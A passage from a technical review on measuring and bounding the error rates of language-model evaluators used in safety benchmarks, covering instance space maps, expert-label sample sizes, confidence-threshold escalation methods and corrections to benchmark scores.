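The researchers used 60% of the items for training, 20% for choosing K and the tolerances, and 20% for the final test. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits and tried values of K from 2 to 9. The tolerance was either zero or one point on the five-point scale for summaries. It was always zero on the three-point scale for retrieval-based answers, because with a tolerance of one point the middle score would always count as correct.

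### The same "good" label as ISA

The first step does what PRELIM does with an absolute standard. The other parts correspond less closely:

| ISA | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|
| Instance | A source text with a summary or answer |
| Algorithm | An evaluator with a fixed prompt |
| Good performance (PRELIM) | A score within the tolerance of the human score |
| Feature selection (SIFTED) | None; the models use all the features |
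| Two coordinates (PILOT) | None |
| Classifier for each algorithm (PYTHIA) | XGBoost model for each evaluator |
| One recommended algorithm | Weighted average of K evaluators |
| Footprint (TRACE) | None |

The team chose the tolerances that made the final scores correlate best with human scores, much as Neelofar and colleagues chose the standard that made their predictions most accurate. A safety laboratory would instead base the tolerance on the harm an error could do.

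Changing an evaluator's prompt also changes some of its "good" labels. Leaving the list of valid scores out of the prompt changed whether Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human score on 56 of 495 summaries (11%).

### Small gains, with one exception

The team measured success by Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The fixed panels were a simple average of all ten evaluators, an average of the best few, and two weighted averages whose weights were the same for every item. The table compares the jury with the best of these four panels and the best of the ten single evaluators:

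| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed panel | Best single evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Summaries: groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Answers: completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Answers: groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Answers: relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The researchers write that their jury system was best in all six categories, but their own figures put it behind on the groundedness of summaries and level with a fixed panel on the relevance of summaries. Most of its gains elsewhere are between 0.01 and 0.05. The comparison is slightly unfair to the jury, because the researchers picked the best panel and the best evaluator after the results were known.

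The large gain on the completeness of answers rests on artificial labels. Few datasets have human scores for completeness, so the researchers gave each reference answer full marks and deleted sentences from it to create worse answers. Deleting sentences shortens an answer, and length is one of the features the reliability models use, so the models may have partly learned how the researchers made the labels. On summaries of Reddit posts that people had scored for completeness, the jury (0.38) did worse than all four fixed panels (0.40 to 0.44), though it beat them on another set with human scores.

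The accuracy of the reliability models matters more for an ISA map than the final scores do. The team reports this accuracy for two of the six tasks. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 for the completeness of summaries and from 0.61 to 0.78 for the groundedness of answers. These models separate good scores from bad ones better than chance, but they make many mistakes.

Some of that accuracy may come from recognising datasets. The first two embedding features were enough to separate the Reddit posts from the news articles and reports. A reliability model can therefore learn that an evaluator does badly on Reddit posts in general without identifying which Reddit summaries the evaluator will score wrongly. A safety laboratory should calculate AUROC within each dataset or harm topic as well as overall.

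The researchers also trained the system on all but one dataset and tested it on the remaining one. In six of seven such tests, it did better than each individual evaluator and a fixed panel, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. In the seventh, on the SummEval collection of news summaries, it scored 0.63, while the fixed panel and two of the individual evaluators scored 0.68.

### What the reliability models learned

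Answer length was among the most useful features for predicting errors on groundedness. All three evaluators that the team examined closely did worse on longer answers, probably because long answers are more often partly supported by the source, while short ones tend to be fully supported or not supported at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the others on short answers but much worse on long ones, where it often gave full marks to unsupported content. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on long answers. On an ISA map, both might have a footprint over the short answers, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's would extend far into the long ones. The jury selected Gemini 2.0 Flash least often for long answers, so the jury's reliability model had learned this pattern.

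The most important features differed between evaluators, but no single group of features was essential. Removing all the embeddings lowered Kendall's tau from 0.488 to 0.471 on the completeness of summaries, and removing the measures of length and special words hardly changed it. The groups probably contain much of the same information, which is a reason to keep the ones people can interpret.

Jury-on-Demand always produces a score, even when none of its evaluators is likely to be right. The selected evaluators had lower predicted reliabilities on the items that the jury got wrong, which suggests that a laboratory could send an item to an expert whenever the highest predicted reliability falls below a threshold. How many errors this would catch depends on how accurate the reliability models are.

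### Do people and models find the same items hard?

An expert might try to save effort by reviewing the items that look difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluators have trouble with the same items as people. They used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, for which 16 systems each summarized 100 news articles. Eight people, three of them experts, had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rate the same summaries.

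A low rating can mean that the summary is poor, that the rater is strict or that the standard is demanding. To separate these causes, the researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

- P(c) is the probability that a rater gives a summary the rating c on one of the four qualities.
- θ is how good the summary is.
- ρ is how strict the rater is.
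- δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that quality.
- τ_c is how hard it is to move up from c to c + 1.

Suppose that θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.2, and τ for the step from 3 to 4 is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.7, so a rating of 4 is about twice (e^0.7) as likely as a rating of 3.

The fitted model gives an expected rating ŷ for every actual rating y. The researchers call the average size of the difference between them residual hardness:

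H = (1/R) × (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |y_R − ŷ_R|)

Here R is the number of raters, and H is calculated for one summary on one quality. If the model predicts 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 for three raters who give 5, 2 and 4, the differences are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, and H is their mean, about 0.87. A high H means that the ratings are far from the model's predictions even after it accounts for the summary, the raters and the standard.

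Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the people's ratings and the evaluators' ratings, then compared the results by rank correlation:

| Measure | All people and all 17 models | Three experts and the seven largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of each summary | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Residual hardness of each summary on each quality | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The larger models agreed with the experts fairly well about which summaries were good, but how hard the models found a summary to rate was almost unrelated to how hard the experts found it. Noise may be part of the reason, since H averages only three differences for the experts. But if the result holds for safety, people's impressions of difficulty will be a poor guide to where an evaluator needs checking. Researchers would then have to test whether a feature such as specialist knowledge predicts the evaluator's measured errors.

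The mismatch was largest for consistency. The researchers called a rating task hard if its H was above the median for that group of raters. By this definition, 75% of the consistency tasks were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people. Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for models because it requires checking each claim against the article. A safety rule that depends on facts, such as whether a stated dose is dangerous, might be hard for models to apply for a similar reason.

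Residual hardness (H) does not measure error against an expert label. If all 17 models gave a bad summary top marks for everything, the Rasch model would estimate its quality as excellent, and H would be small. H can therefore miss mistakes that the evaluators share.

### How little an AUROC of 0.63 helps

Cong and colleagues then tried to predict which cases were easy for people but hard for models. Of the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, 1,494 (23.3%) fit this description. The share would be 25% if difficulty for people and difficulty for models were unrelated. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with the words in the article and summary, their lengths, the numbers of digits and negations, and whether the system had copied sentences or written new ones as inputs. Its AUROC was 0.63 overall, ranging from 0.62 for coherence to 0.72 for relevance.

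To see what this means for expert review, suppose that 23.3% of items are hard, and that the predicted risks of hard and easy items follow two bell curves of equal width. A given AUROC then leads to these results:

| AUROC | Hard items found by reviewing the riskiest 20% | Share to review to find 90% of hard items | Hard items among the safest-looking 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 20% | 90% | 23% |
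| 0.63 | 31% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.78 | 47% | 65% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 72% | 32% | 0.2% |

With an AUROC of 0.63, experts who reviewed the 1,280 of 6,400 cases ranked most likely to be hard would find about 460 of the 1,494 hard ones, compared with about 300 in a random sample. They would miss more than 1,000. To find nine out of ten hard cases, they would have to review 82% of all cases, only slightly fewer than the 90% needed with random selection. Even with an AUROC of 0.78, the best result in the Jury-on-Demand study, they would have to review about two-thirds of all cases to find that many.

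The last column matters most for a trusted region. At 0.63, the items that look safest are still hard 13% of the time. If only 5% of all items were hard, that figure would fall to about 2.4%, but a weak predictor would still only halve the risk. In the earlier example, a missed harm costs as much as 50 expert reviews, so a laboratory could accept a pass only if the chance of harm was below 2%.

The real predictor may be even weaker on new material. Its average precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly hard, averaged over different thresholds) was 0.34 in the main test, compared with 0.23 for a random ranking. It fell to 0.29 when Cong and colleagues kept all the summaries of each article together, so that the predictor was tested only on articles it had not processed before.

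A low AUROC does not rule out a useful region, however, because it averages over the whole collection. Suppose that 233 of 1,000 items are hard, and that a feature identifies 200 items of which none is hard but can't distinguish between the other 800. Its AUROC is also 0.63:

(200 + 0.5 × 567) / 767 = 0.63

The feature identifies 200 of the 767 easy items. Each hard item ranks above those 200 and ties with the other 567, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The predictor is useless for four-fifths of the items, but a laboratory could accept the evaluator's scores on the remaining fifth. AUROC can't distinguish this case from one in which errors are spread over the whole map, so a laboratory should also measure the error rate inside each proposed region using new expert labels.

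### Uses of ISA with language models so far

Nine further literature searches in December 2026 found no study that uses ISA to map the prompts on which a language model succeeds and fails. In similar work without ISA, *Representing LLMs in Prompt Semantic Task Space*, Kashani, Mendelson and Nemcovsky represent each language model as a linear operation on prompt embeddings to choose the best model for a task.

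The nearest study that combines ISA with language models is *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), but its instances are optimisation problems. The study used language models' internal representations in place of ISA's usual features to predict which algorithm would do best on each problem. The two sets of features were about equally accurate. The only statistically significant difference was on bin packing, where the language models' representations were 4.1 percentage points more accurate. Such representations can therefore carry enough information to choose an algorithm.

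In *Beyond Average Performance* (2026), a language model writes new optimisation algorithms, often for problems that lack good features. The method groups instances by how well earlier algorithms did on them instead of using features. To apply it, a safety laboratory would first need expert labels for the items, as with other features based on evaluators' past results.

*PyHard* (2021), which maps the individual observations in a dataset, has a similar limitation. Its features measure how hard an observation is to classify, and one of them, N1, depends on whether nearby observations belong to a different class. Calculating N1 therefore requires the observation's own class. N1 is useful for explaining errors in a labelled dataset, but using it to place new items on the map would leak the expert label.

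Researchers have also used ISA in safety testing outside language models. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps 6,122 driving tests for self-driving cars to show which features most affect the outcome, so that testers can choose effective tests and save money. The study treats the outcome of each test as given, whereas users of a safety benchmark have to check whether its evaluator recorded the outcome correctly.

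The Jury-on-Demand experiment already has the data needed for a first ISA map of evaluators: thousands of items with human scores, features that don't depend on the evaluators, and a good or not-good label for each of ten evaluators. Running PILOT and TRACE on this data would show whether the errors cluster in regions that people can describe. A safety laboratory would have to build its own dataset, with expert labels for harm instead of scores for summaries.

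## How much expert labelling does it take to trust a region?

Suppose a map has ten regions, an evaluator is wrong on 10% of the items in each, and experts label 20 items drawn at random from each region. There is a 73% chance that at least one region's labelled sample contains no errors. In that case, a laboratory that picked the region with the fewest errors would report a purity of 100% for an evaluator that is wrong one time in ten. A laboratory therefore can't use the same labels both to choose a region and to measure how reliable the evaluator is there.

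### Separating the drawing from the test

PYTHIA's cross-validation solves only part of this problem, because SIFTED and PILOT have already used every label, and TRACE has no cross-validation. As Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe it, PYTHIA also uses cross-validation to choose among 30 settings for each SVM, so the accuracy it reports is that of the best setting.

A laboratory can avoid the problem by dividing its labelled items into three sets:

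1. **Build the map.** Run PRELIM, SIFTED and PILOT on the first set, and save the scaling, the features and the weights.
2. **Choose the regions.** Place the second set on the finished map, draw the candidate regions and decide what error rate is acceptable in each.
3. **Test the regions.** Freeze the evaluator, the map and the borders. Then have experts label fresh items drawn at random from each region.

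The laboratory can keep down the cost of the third set by first placing unlabelled items on the map, then paying experts to label only those that fall inside a candidate region.

Items that share a prompt or a conversation should stay in the same set, and they provide less evidence in the test than the same number of independent items. If a region fails the test and the laboratory moves the region's border to exclude the errors, it has used the test labels to draw the region and needs new labels to test it.

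### How many labels a test needs

If the evaluator's true error rate in a region is p, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs enough items to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 items without an error. For 1%, it needs 299. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the error rate as 3/n.

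Testing several regions at once makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If ten regions each have an error rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one will pass a 59-item test is about 39%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk at 5% by dividing it among the tests, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula raises the requirement from 59 items per region to 104.

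If the test does find errors, the laboratory can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest error rate at which a result with so few errors would still occur 5% of the time (or 0.5%, with ten regions). The table shows how many items each region needs:

| Errors found in the region | One region, rate below 5% | One region, rate below 1% | Ten regions, rates below 5% | Ten regions, rates below 1% |
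|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 104 | 528 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 146 | 740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 182 | 924 |

If the labels reveal no evaluator errors, ten regions need 1,040 labels in total for the 5% limit and 5,280 for the 1% limit. At one minute per label, that is about 17 or 88 hours of reading, compared with 2,600 hours for all the HELM Safety responses. Specialists may need much longer than a minute per label.

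The invented footprint, with 80 items and 95% purity, is weak evidence by this standard. Even if its four errors had come from a fresh test, they would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 11%.

The laboratory has to fix the number of items before the test begins. If it labelled 59 items and, whenever it found one error, continued to 93 in the hope of finding no more, a region with a true error rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time.

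Many good regions also fail the smallest test, which allows no errors in 59 random items. A region with a true error rate of 1% would fail it 45% of the time. A test that allows four errors in 181 items supports the same 5% limit, and the same region would pass it about 96% of the time. A laboratory that expects a few errors should therefore use the larger test from the start.

### Why missed harms need their own count

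A random sample of 59 items from a region where 5% of responses are harmful contains about three harmful ones on average. An evaluator that labels every response safe would fail this test if the sample contained even one harmful response, but there is a 5% chance that it contains none. Even if the evaluator flags all three, three successes are very weak evidence of how often it misses harm.

To show that an evaluator misses fewer than 5% of harmful responses, the laboratory needs 59 harmful responses, and the evaluator must flag all of them. At the 3.66% rate of harm that Mishra and colleagues found, experts would have to label about 1,600 random responses to find that many. Labelling only the responses that the evaluator flags would be faster, but it would exclude every harmful response that the evaluator missed. Using another evaluator's flags to choose responses isn't safe either, because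 the two evaluators may miss the same ones.

Testing the passes directly takes less work. If experts label 299 randomly chosen responses that the evaluator passed and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its passes are wrong. A laboratory needs this error rate to decide whether to accept a pass, but the rate depends on how common harmful responses are.

For example, suppose 1% of the responses in a region are harmful, and the evaluator misses half of them but raises no false alarms. Only 0.5% of its passes are wrong. If the next model responds harmfully 10% of the time in that region, 5.3% of the passes will be wrong, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. A laboratory should therefore test the passes before relying on the evaluator in a region, and gradually collect harmful responses to measure what fraction the evaluator misses.

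### When to send an item to an expert

Items outside every tested region still go to an expert. Inside a tested region, the laboratory can now compare costs using the upper limits from its tests. The rule needs the costs of an expert review (R), a missed harm (M) and a false alarm (F):

- Accept a pass if the upper limit on the share of wrong passes is no more than R/M.
- Accept a flag if the upper limit on the share of wrong flags is no more than R/F.
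- Otherwise, ask an expert.

With the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 50 for a missed harm, the laboratory can accept passes without review if fewer than 2% are harmful. If a false alarm costs 4, it can accept flags without review if fewer than 25% are false alarms. In one region, experts label 149 random passes and find no harm, which is just enough to support a rate below 2%. They also label 40 random flags and find that 14 (35%) are false alarms. The laboratory should accept the passes in this region and have experts review the flags.

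The table shows what this means for 1,000 new items from the region, of which the evaluator passes 900 and flags 100:

| Policy | Cost if 0.5% of passes are wrong | Cost if 2% of passes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept every verdict | 365 | 1,040 |
| Accept passes, review flags | 325 | 1,000 |

At the upper limit, accepting the passes costs as much as reviewing them. If the true rate is lower, the laboratory saves money. At 0.5%, each accepted pass saves 75% of the cost of a review, so the laboratory recovers the cost of the 149 test labels after about 200 passes. Testing a region that few new items will enter isn't worth the expense.

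By the rule of three, the laboratory needs about 3 × M/R expert labels with no missed harm before it can accept the evaluator's passes without review. If a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 expert reviews (M/R = 1,000), that is about 3,000 labels. For the worst hazards, it may be cheaper to keep reviewing everything.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar system for content moderation. A separate model estimates how likely a language model is to have made an error, and the system uses this estimate and the operating constraints to decide which cases to send to human reviewers. The paper suggests that a later version could choose between reviewers with different levels of expertise. A safety laboratory could likewise send only the items that need specialist knowledge to its most expensive experts.

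### Trust or Escalate

A laboratory can also choose a confidence threshold and accept every verdict above it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a guarantee. Its evaluators choose the better of two responses, and the reference is the response that most human annotators chose.

The method starts with about 500 human-labelled items. It first sets a very high confidence threshold, accepts only the evaluator's verdicts above it, and calculates an upper bound on their error rate, much as in the region test. It then lowers the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the user's limit, and keeps the last threshold that passed. This procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, needs no Bonferroni correction. Because it stops at the first failure, it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by chance.

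Jung and colleagues also developed a better measure of confidence. They gave the evaluator examples of several annotators' choices, had it imitate each annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Compared with using GPT-4's stated confidence on AlpacaEval, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.215 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72.

In the full system, a cheap model scores each item first. If its confidence is too low, the item goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The table shows the results of 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations, with a target of 85% agreement:

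| Method | Items given a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled items | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The chosen threshold missed the target in almost half of the splits without the upper bound, but with it the success rate was close to the 90% the method was set to guarantee. The system also met its targets in more than 90% of splits when the labelled items and the test items came from different models. Annotators agreed with one another less often on the items the system left undecided (82%) than on the others (90%), so some of the undecided items may have had no clear answer.

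A safety laboratory would need a much stricter limit than 15% disagreement. For a 2% limit at the same 90% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 114 labelled items to pass, even with no errors. The sequence therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts that many.

### Cheaper and broader versions of the guarantee

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that requires fewer labels. It scores each accepted verdict on the labelled items −α if correct and 1 − α if wrong, where α is the permitted error rate. It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the scores add up to −1 or less. For a permitted error rate of 5%, 20 correct verdicts with no wrong ones are enough, compared with 59 in the region test.

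The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled items. With a limit of 10%, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Many individual splits probably exceeded 10%, and a laboratory with only one set of labels can't know whether its own threshold keeps errors within the limit.

An unsure evaluator can also look for more information before the item goes to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on factual questions. If the evaluator's confidence is too low, it receives web search results and tries again. The item goes to human review only if the second attempt is also uncertain. This might help with safety rules that depend on facts.

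The system has two thresholds, one for each attempt, and its basic guarantee applies only to a pair fixed in advance. The main method searches many pairs on the same labels and keeps the one that accepts the most items, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. A more cautious version applies a Bonferroni correction. If each threshold had 100 possible values, there would be 10,000 pairs, and the correction would raise the number of error-free items needed for a 5% error limit from 59 to 238. A laboratory that tries thousands of region borders on one set of test labels would need more labels for the same reason.

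### Stopping and routing a panel

A laboratory with several evaluators has to decide which to run on each item. Zhu and colleagues sort candidates by what they add to the evaluators already in use. A copy adds nothing, so their method drops it. A complement improves predictions across all items, so it runs on every item. A specialist improves predictions only for a particular kind of item, so it runs only on those items. The method stops adding evaluators when no candidate reduces squared error on held-out items by more than a set amount.

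On JailbreakBench, lowering that amount from 0.02 to 0.001 increased the average number of evaluators used per item from 1.0 to 3.7 and accuracy from 83.5% to 86.9%. In another test, adding four exact copies of one evaluator did not change the method's choices. A method that combined all the evaluators' votes became less accurate because it counted the copied evaluator's vote five times.

The choice of specialists was unstable. With about 150 labelled responses for building each JailbreakBench panel, no specialist was selected for the same kind of item in five or more of the ten random splits. Halving the number of labels barely changed accuracy but produced plans that had little in common with the originals. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping only the choices that recur and collecting more labels before relying on the rest. They state that checking for recurrence gives no statistical guarantee.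 The stopping rule gives none either. It shows that another evaluator would not have helped much on the held-out items, but it does not limit how many errors could remain.

### Guarantees on average and within a region

An overall guarantee for accepted verdicts can hold even when the evaluator is usually wrong in one region. Of the 1,000 invented responses that an evaluator passed with 93% confidence, it was wrong on 6.9%. Accepting them all would satisfy a 10% limit on the error rate, even though the evaluator was wrong on 60% of the calmly worded responses.

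Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this problem in models answering multiple-choice questions. They set one confidence threshold for all questions, with an error limit of 10%, then changed the mix of easy and hard questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Their solution gives each group its own threshold and applies a Bonferroni correction across the groups. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, exceeded the limit in 11% of trials with a single threshold, before any change in the mixture. Separate thresholds reduced this to none of 500 trials, but the model then answered only 48% of the questions, down from 85%.

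The researchers ignored groups with fewer than 30 labelled questions. With a 10% limit, 29 error-free answers are enough for a single group, but correcting for five groups raises the minimum to 44. A group of 30 would therefore meet the size rule but could not pass the corrected test.

Deciding separately for each group can also save expert time. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) considers groups in which the confidence score is unrelated to errors. Raising the confidence threshold within such a group doesn't improve accuracy, so the only useful decision is whether to accept the whole group. A single threshold for all groups would reject many good verdicts in the easy groups to lower the average error rate.

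The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Does the limit hold in each region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region test with fresh labels | Error rate in the region, with 95% confidence | Fixed border; random, independent items | Yes, for the regions tested |
| Jung and colleagues | Error rate among accepted verdicts, with a chosen confidence | Labelled items come at random from the same source as new ones | No, only on average |
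| *SCOPE* | Error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over possible sets of labels | Labelled and new items are interchangeable | No, only on average |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Error rate among accepted verdicts, with a chosen confidence | As for Jung and colleagues; thresholds fixed in advance or corrected for the search | No, only on average |
| Salem and colleagues | Error rate in every group, with a chosen confidence | Groups defined in advance; separate labels for each level of grouping | Yes, if the regions are the groups |
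| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing | Held-out items resemble new ones | No |

All the limits assume that new items resemble the labelled ones, and testing a new model can break that assumption. A region's limit also applies only to the average error rate across its items. An evaluator with an error rate of 4% in a region of 1,000 items could be wrong on all 40 items of one kind.

### Estimating the benchmark's overall score

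A benchmark has to publish a score for the tested model as well as verdicts on individual items. If the laboratory simply adds up the evaluator's verdicts, their errors carry over into the score. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, corrects the score with a random sample of expert labels:

estimated score = (1/N) × [sum of xᵢ over all N items + sum of (yᵢ − xᵢ)/πᵢ over the reviewed items]

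Here xᵢ is the evaluator's score for item i, yᵢ is the expert's, and πᵢ is the probability that the laboratory would select the item for review. An item with a 2% chance of review stands for about 50 similar items, so its correction counts 50 times. The laboratory sets these probabilities itself, so the estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is poor.

Suppose that a benchmark has 10,000 responses. Trusted regions contain 8,000 of them, and the laboratory reviews a random 2% of those (160). Experts review all of the other 2,000:

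| Part of the benchmark | Flagged by the evaluator | Found by experts | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted regions (8,000) | 400 | 2 missed harms, 1 false alarm | 50 | +50 |
| Everything else (2,000) | 500 | 250 missed harms, 50 false alarms | 1 | +200 |

The evaluator flagged 900 responses, or 9.0%. After the corrections, the estimate is 1,150 harmful responses, or 11.5%. The margin of error is roughly 1.7 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the three errors in the trusted regions, each of which counts 50 times.

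If every item has the same chance of review, the correction is just the average difference between the expert's and the evaluator's scores. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance, which is

p(1 − p)/n + (e − b²)/m

where n is the number of items with only an evaluator's score, m is the number with an expert label as well, p is the share that the evaluator flags, e is its error rate, and b is the difference between p and the true share of harmful items.

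With expert labels alone, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/m, where θ is the true share. The evaluator therefore helps only if e − b² is smaller than θ(1 − θ). If 3.66% of responses are harmful, an evaluator that is wrong on more than about 3.5% of all responses generally makes the estimate less precise than expert labels alone would.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the evaluator's scores less weight when they add little, but it still needs enough labels to estimate that weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items.

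*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects the evaluator's bias, and divides the expert labels between types of response to reduce the margin of error. Its estimate can remain unbiased when the labelled items differ from the benchmark, but only under an assumption about the evaluator.

Kim shows how to calculate the number of expert labels needed from R², the share of the variation in experts' scores that the evaluator's scores can predict. To match the precision of n* expert labels alone, a laboratory needs at least n* × (1 − R²) expert labels, however many items the evaluator scores. With an R² of 0.7, 65 expert labels and 2,000 evaluator scores are as precise as 200 expert labels alone.

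When harm is rare, an evaluator can have a high agreement rate and a low R². Evaluator A in the example from Collot and colleagues agreed with the labels 85% of the time, but its verdicts imply an R² of only about 0.18. A laboratory using it would still need at least 164 expert labels to match an estimate based on 200 expert labels alone. A small pilot study can overestimate R², which would leave the laboratory with too few expert labels. Kim therefore suggests planning with a cautious value.

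Reviewing trusted regions less often than others saves some labels. In one of Kim's examples, the evaluator scores 500 items of a kind it predicts well (R² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (R² of 0.3). The design that needs the fewest labels reviews 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. By Kim's formula, reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

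The review rate in a trusted region can be low but not zero. An item with no chance of review has no valid weight, and leaving it out of the correction means assuming the evaluator is right about it. If the evaluator missed harm in 1% of the 8,000 trusted responses, the published score would be 0.8 percentage points too low, and labels from elsewhere on the map wouldn't reveal the error, however many there were. A random review of 160 of those responses has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the missed harms.

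## Does the map hold for new models, prompts and evaluators?

A region's tested error limit holds only while the evaluator stays the same and new items resemble those that experts labelled. Both conditions can fail, because benchmarks are used to test new models, their owners add prompts, and companies update the models that serve as evaluators. Distribution shift is a difference between the items on which a laboratory checked an evaluator and those on which it uses the evaluator. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names the tested model, the prompting method and the subject of the request as three sources of this shift in adversarial testing. A new evaluator version changes where errors occur on the map, even though the items keep their positions.

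### What a laboratory can detect without labels

An evaluator's overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_R e_R

where w is the share of items that fall in a region of the map, e is the evaluator's error rate there, and R is the number of regions. The laboratory can count the shares as soon as it has the responses, but it needs expert labels to measure the error rates. In this invented example, region A is trusted and region B is not:

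| | Share in A | Share in B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tested model | 90% | 10% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| New model whose items move | 60% | 40% | 2% | 20% | 9.2% |
| New model whose items stay put | 90% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 12.8% |

The first new model causes little trouble. More of its items fall in region B, so experts review more of them. The second new model's items are spread across the map in the same way as the original's, but the evaluator makes six times as many errors in the trusted region.

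### A new tested model

A fixed evaluator gives the same text the same verdict, apart from random variation between runs. So if its error rate changes at one place on the map while the experts' standard stays the same, the new texts must differ from the old ones in a way that the coordinates don't capture. The difference could be in style, as in the stories that Eiras and colleagues tested.

A laboratory can look for such differences without labels. It takes the old and new models' responses from one region of the map and trains a classifier on their text embeddings to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on responses it was not trained on, the groups differ in a way the map does not capture. That difference may be harmless, such as a favourite phrase, so the result only shows which regions experts should label first.

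A small random sample can then serve as an alarm. Suppose experts label 30 of the new model's items in each trusted region, and the laboratory suspends any region with two or more errors. This rule would suspend a region whose error rate has risen to 10% in 82% of cases, and one still at 1% in about 4%. Passing this check does not show that a region's error rate is below 5%, because showing that still takes at least 59 labels.

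Training a model against an evaluator, or selecting outputs by its scores, can make the evaluator's past accuracy misleading.

### New prompts

New prompts are easier to notice if they lead to items in empty parts of the map. In the software-testing study by Neelofar and colleagues, 266 of the Java classes came from a library of data structures. These classes occupy a small area that contains few classes from other open-source projects, and all six testing techniques do well on most of them. A researcher who had mapped only the data structures would have rated all six techniques very highly, but on adding the other classes would have seen that they fell mostly outside that area.

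*Towards Reliable AI* (2023), a study of tests for autonomous vehicles, measures coverage by dividing the area that the test cases cover by the area inside the estimated boundary for possible cases. The calculation needs no labels, so a safety laboratory could do it before and after adding prompts. The ratio doesn't measure how densely the test cases fill the area, and it depends on a boundary estimated from the features already in use.

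Unfamiliar items can also land in the middle of the map. Both PRELIM's limit on extreme values and the projection can hide how unusual an item is. For example, if one feature has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 in the two coordinates and another has −0.5 and −0.3, an item four standard deviations above average on both can land at the centre. The laboratory should therefore compare each new item's original feature values, before any limits or projection, with those of the labelled items. A prompt about a hazard the suite has never covered needs a separate check because it would have a zero in every topic column.

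Such prompts are likely to appear eventually. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers. Only five address problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely include in safety tests, such as distribution shift.

### A new evaluator version

When only the evaluator changes, the existing expert labels remain valid, so the laboratory can rescore the labelled items without paying for more labels.

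A laboratory should not assume that a newer version of an evaluator is better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares five pairs of model versions that graded essays. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. The study used a hosted service on which the model behind a given name can change. A laboratory that relies on such a service should regularly rescore some fixed items, even without an announced update.

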